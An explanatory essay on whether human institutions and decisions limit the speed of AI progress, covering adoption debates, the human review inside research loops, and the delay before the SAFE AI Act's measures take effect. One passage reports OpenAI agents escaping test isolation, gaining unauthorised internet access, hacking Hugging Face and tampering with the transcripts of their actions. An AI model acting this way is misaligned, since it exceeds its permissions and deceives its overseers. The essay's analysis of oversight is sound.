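*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that people will set the pace. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the building of useful products, the first use of those products, and their slower spread through the economy as organisations change how they work. They argue that fast progress in methods does little to speed up the later stages.

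Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity did not rise until about forty years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. They also had to retrain workers and managers, and better motors could not have replaced that training.

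Some delays exist for good reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers studied it in a hospital. Hospitals are right to test such tools before relying on them, even though this slows adoption.

The evidence on adoption supports both sides. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people were using it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

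Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that individuals don't wait for institutions before using AI, and that many doctors, lawyers and programmers were consulting chatbots long before their employers had a policy on them. They also doubted that the history of tools is a good guide to AI that can work on its own. A company has to redesign a factory to benefit from a motor, but it may be able to give an AI worker the same instructions it gives a human.

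Their strongest point is that an intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies, which adopt their own models at once. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would then delay the benefits of AI but not the development of the next model. This answers much of the historical evidence, since factories were slow to adopt electric motors, but those motors did not design better ones in the meantime.

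Both sides found more agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote together. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, but that AI this capable would not behave like one if companies built and deployed it soon. The adoption of today's models therefore can't settle their dispute, which is about whether companies can build much stronger AI before the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe begin to matter.

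### Human decisions inside the loop

Whether slow human processes hold back AI research depends on where they occur. The Covid vaccines illustrate a bottleneck outside the AI research loop. Moderna's scientists settled on a design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so AI could hardly have shortened that stage. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Nearly all of the eleven months went on trials, manufacturing and review, even though governments were moving far faster than usual. These delays would not have slowed the development of AI.

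Delays of this kind can also make fast progress more dangerous. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people must manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. These slow steps would delay the vaccine without slowing the virus. They are less worried about computer security, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI.

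They also concede that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. Cunningham and colleagues add that political and regulatory limits could slow the deployment of AI substantially, even if the loop became strong enough to sustain itself. Slower deployment would also leave companies with less revenue to spend on chips.

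Decisions inside AI companies affect the loop directly. Suppose one round of improvement takes twelve weeks: eight weeks of research that AI can speed up, and four weeks in which people review results, check safety and choose what to do next. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the round takes 4.8 weeks, so progress is 2.5 times as fast. Progress can never be more than three times as fast as long as the human work takes four weeks.

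At first, removing the human decisions would have made the round only 1.5 times as fast, but once AI has sped up the research, it would make the round six times as fast. As AI improves, a company gains more by removing people from the decisions, especially if it thinks a competitor will. People can slow the loop for as long as they insist on making the decisions, but they give up a larger speedup with every improvement in the research.

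There are signs that people are already becoming less closely involved in research. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People were still closely involved in the remaining three quarters or so.

No equivalent of Lean exists for most of these decisions. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A proof checker such as Lean is an excellent signal and a benchmark score is a weaker one, but nobody has a reliable automatic test of whether a research direction is wise or a new model is safe.

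Even the records people use for checking may be unreliable. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. Instead, the agents communicated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Reviewers who depend on such transcripts would need to verify them first, which takes more time.

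### Comparing the speeds

The difference in speed between institutions and research is clearest in lawmaking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If AI now improves twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years did at the old pace.

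The table shows the result for other speed-ups, including both ends of METR's range (1.3 and 3).

| Pace relative to before | Progress during the 18 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 |
| Rises steadily from 2 to 4 | 4.3 |

Even if the pace of progress stayed the same, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow 18-fold before the measures began, since it has recently doubled every 131 days. If legislators passed the law because AI could do a day's work unaided, AI could do more than three weeks' work by the time the law took effect. The time Congress needs to debate and pass the law would add to this delay.

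Three years of progress on tasks that a computer can grade doesn't mean three years of change in medicine, industry or daily life. A law also doesn't have to be updated for every new model. Once evaluators with the power to act were working inside the companies, they could respond to a dangerous result within days, and the long delay in putting them there would occur only once.

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in, because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. For example, a government could agree now on which test results would trigger a limit and who would impose it. Without such preparation, if the pace doubled, Congress would have to cut the 18 months to nine just to keep up.
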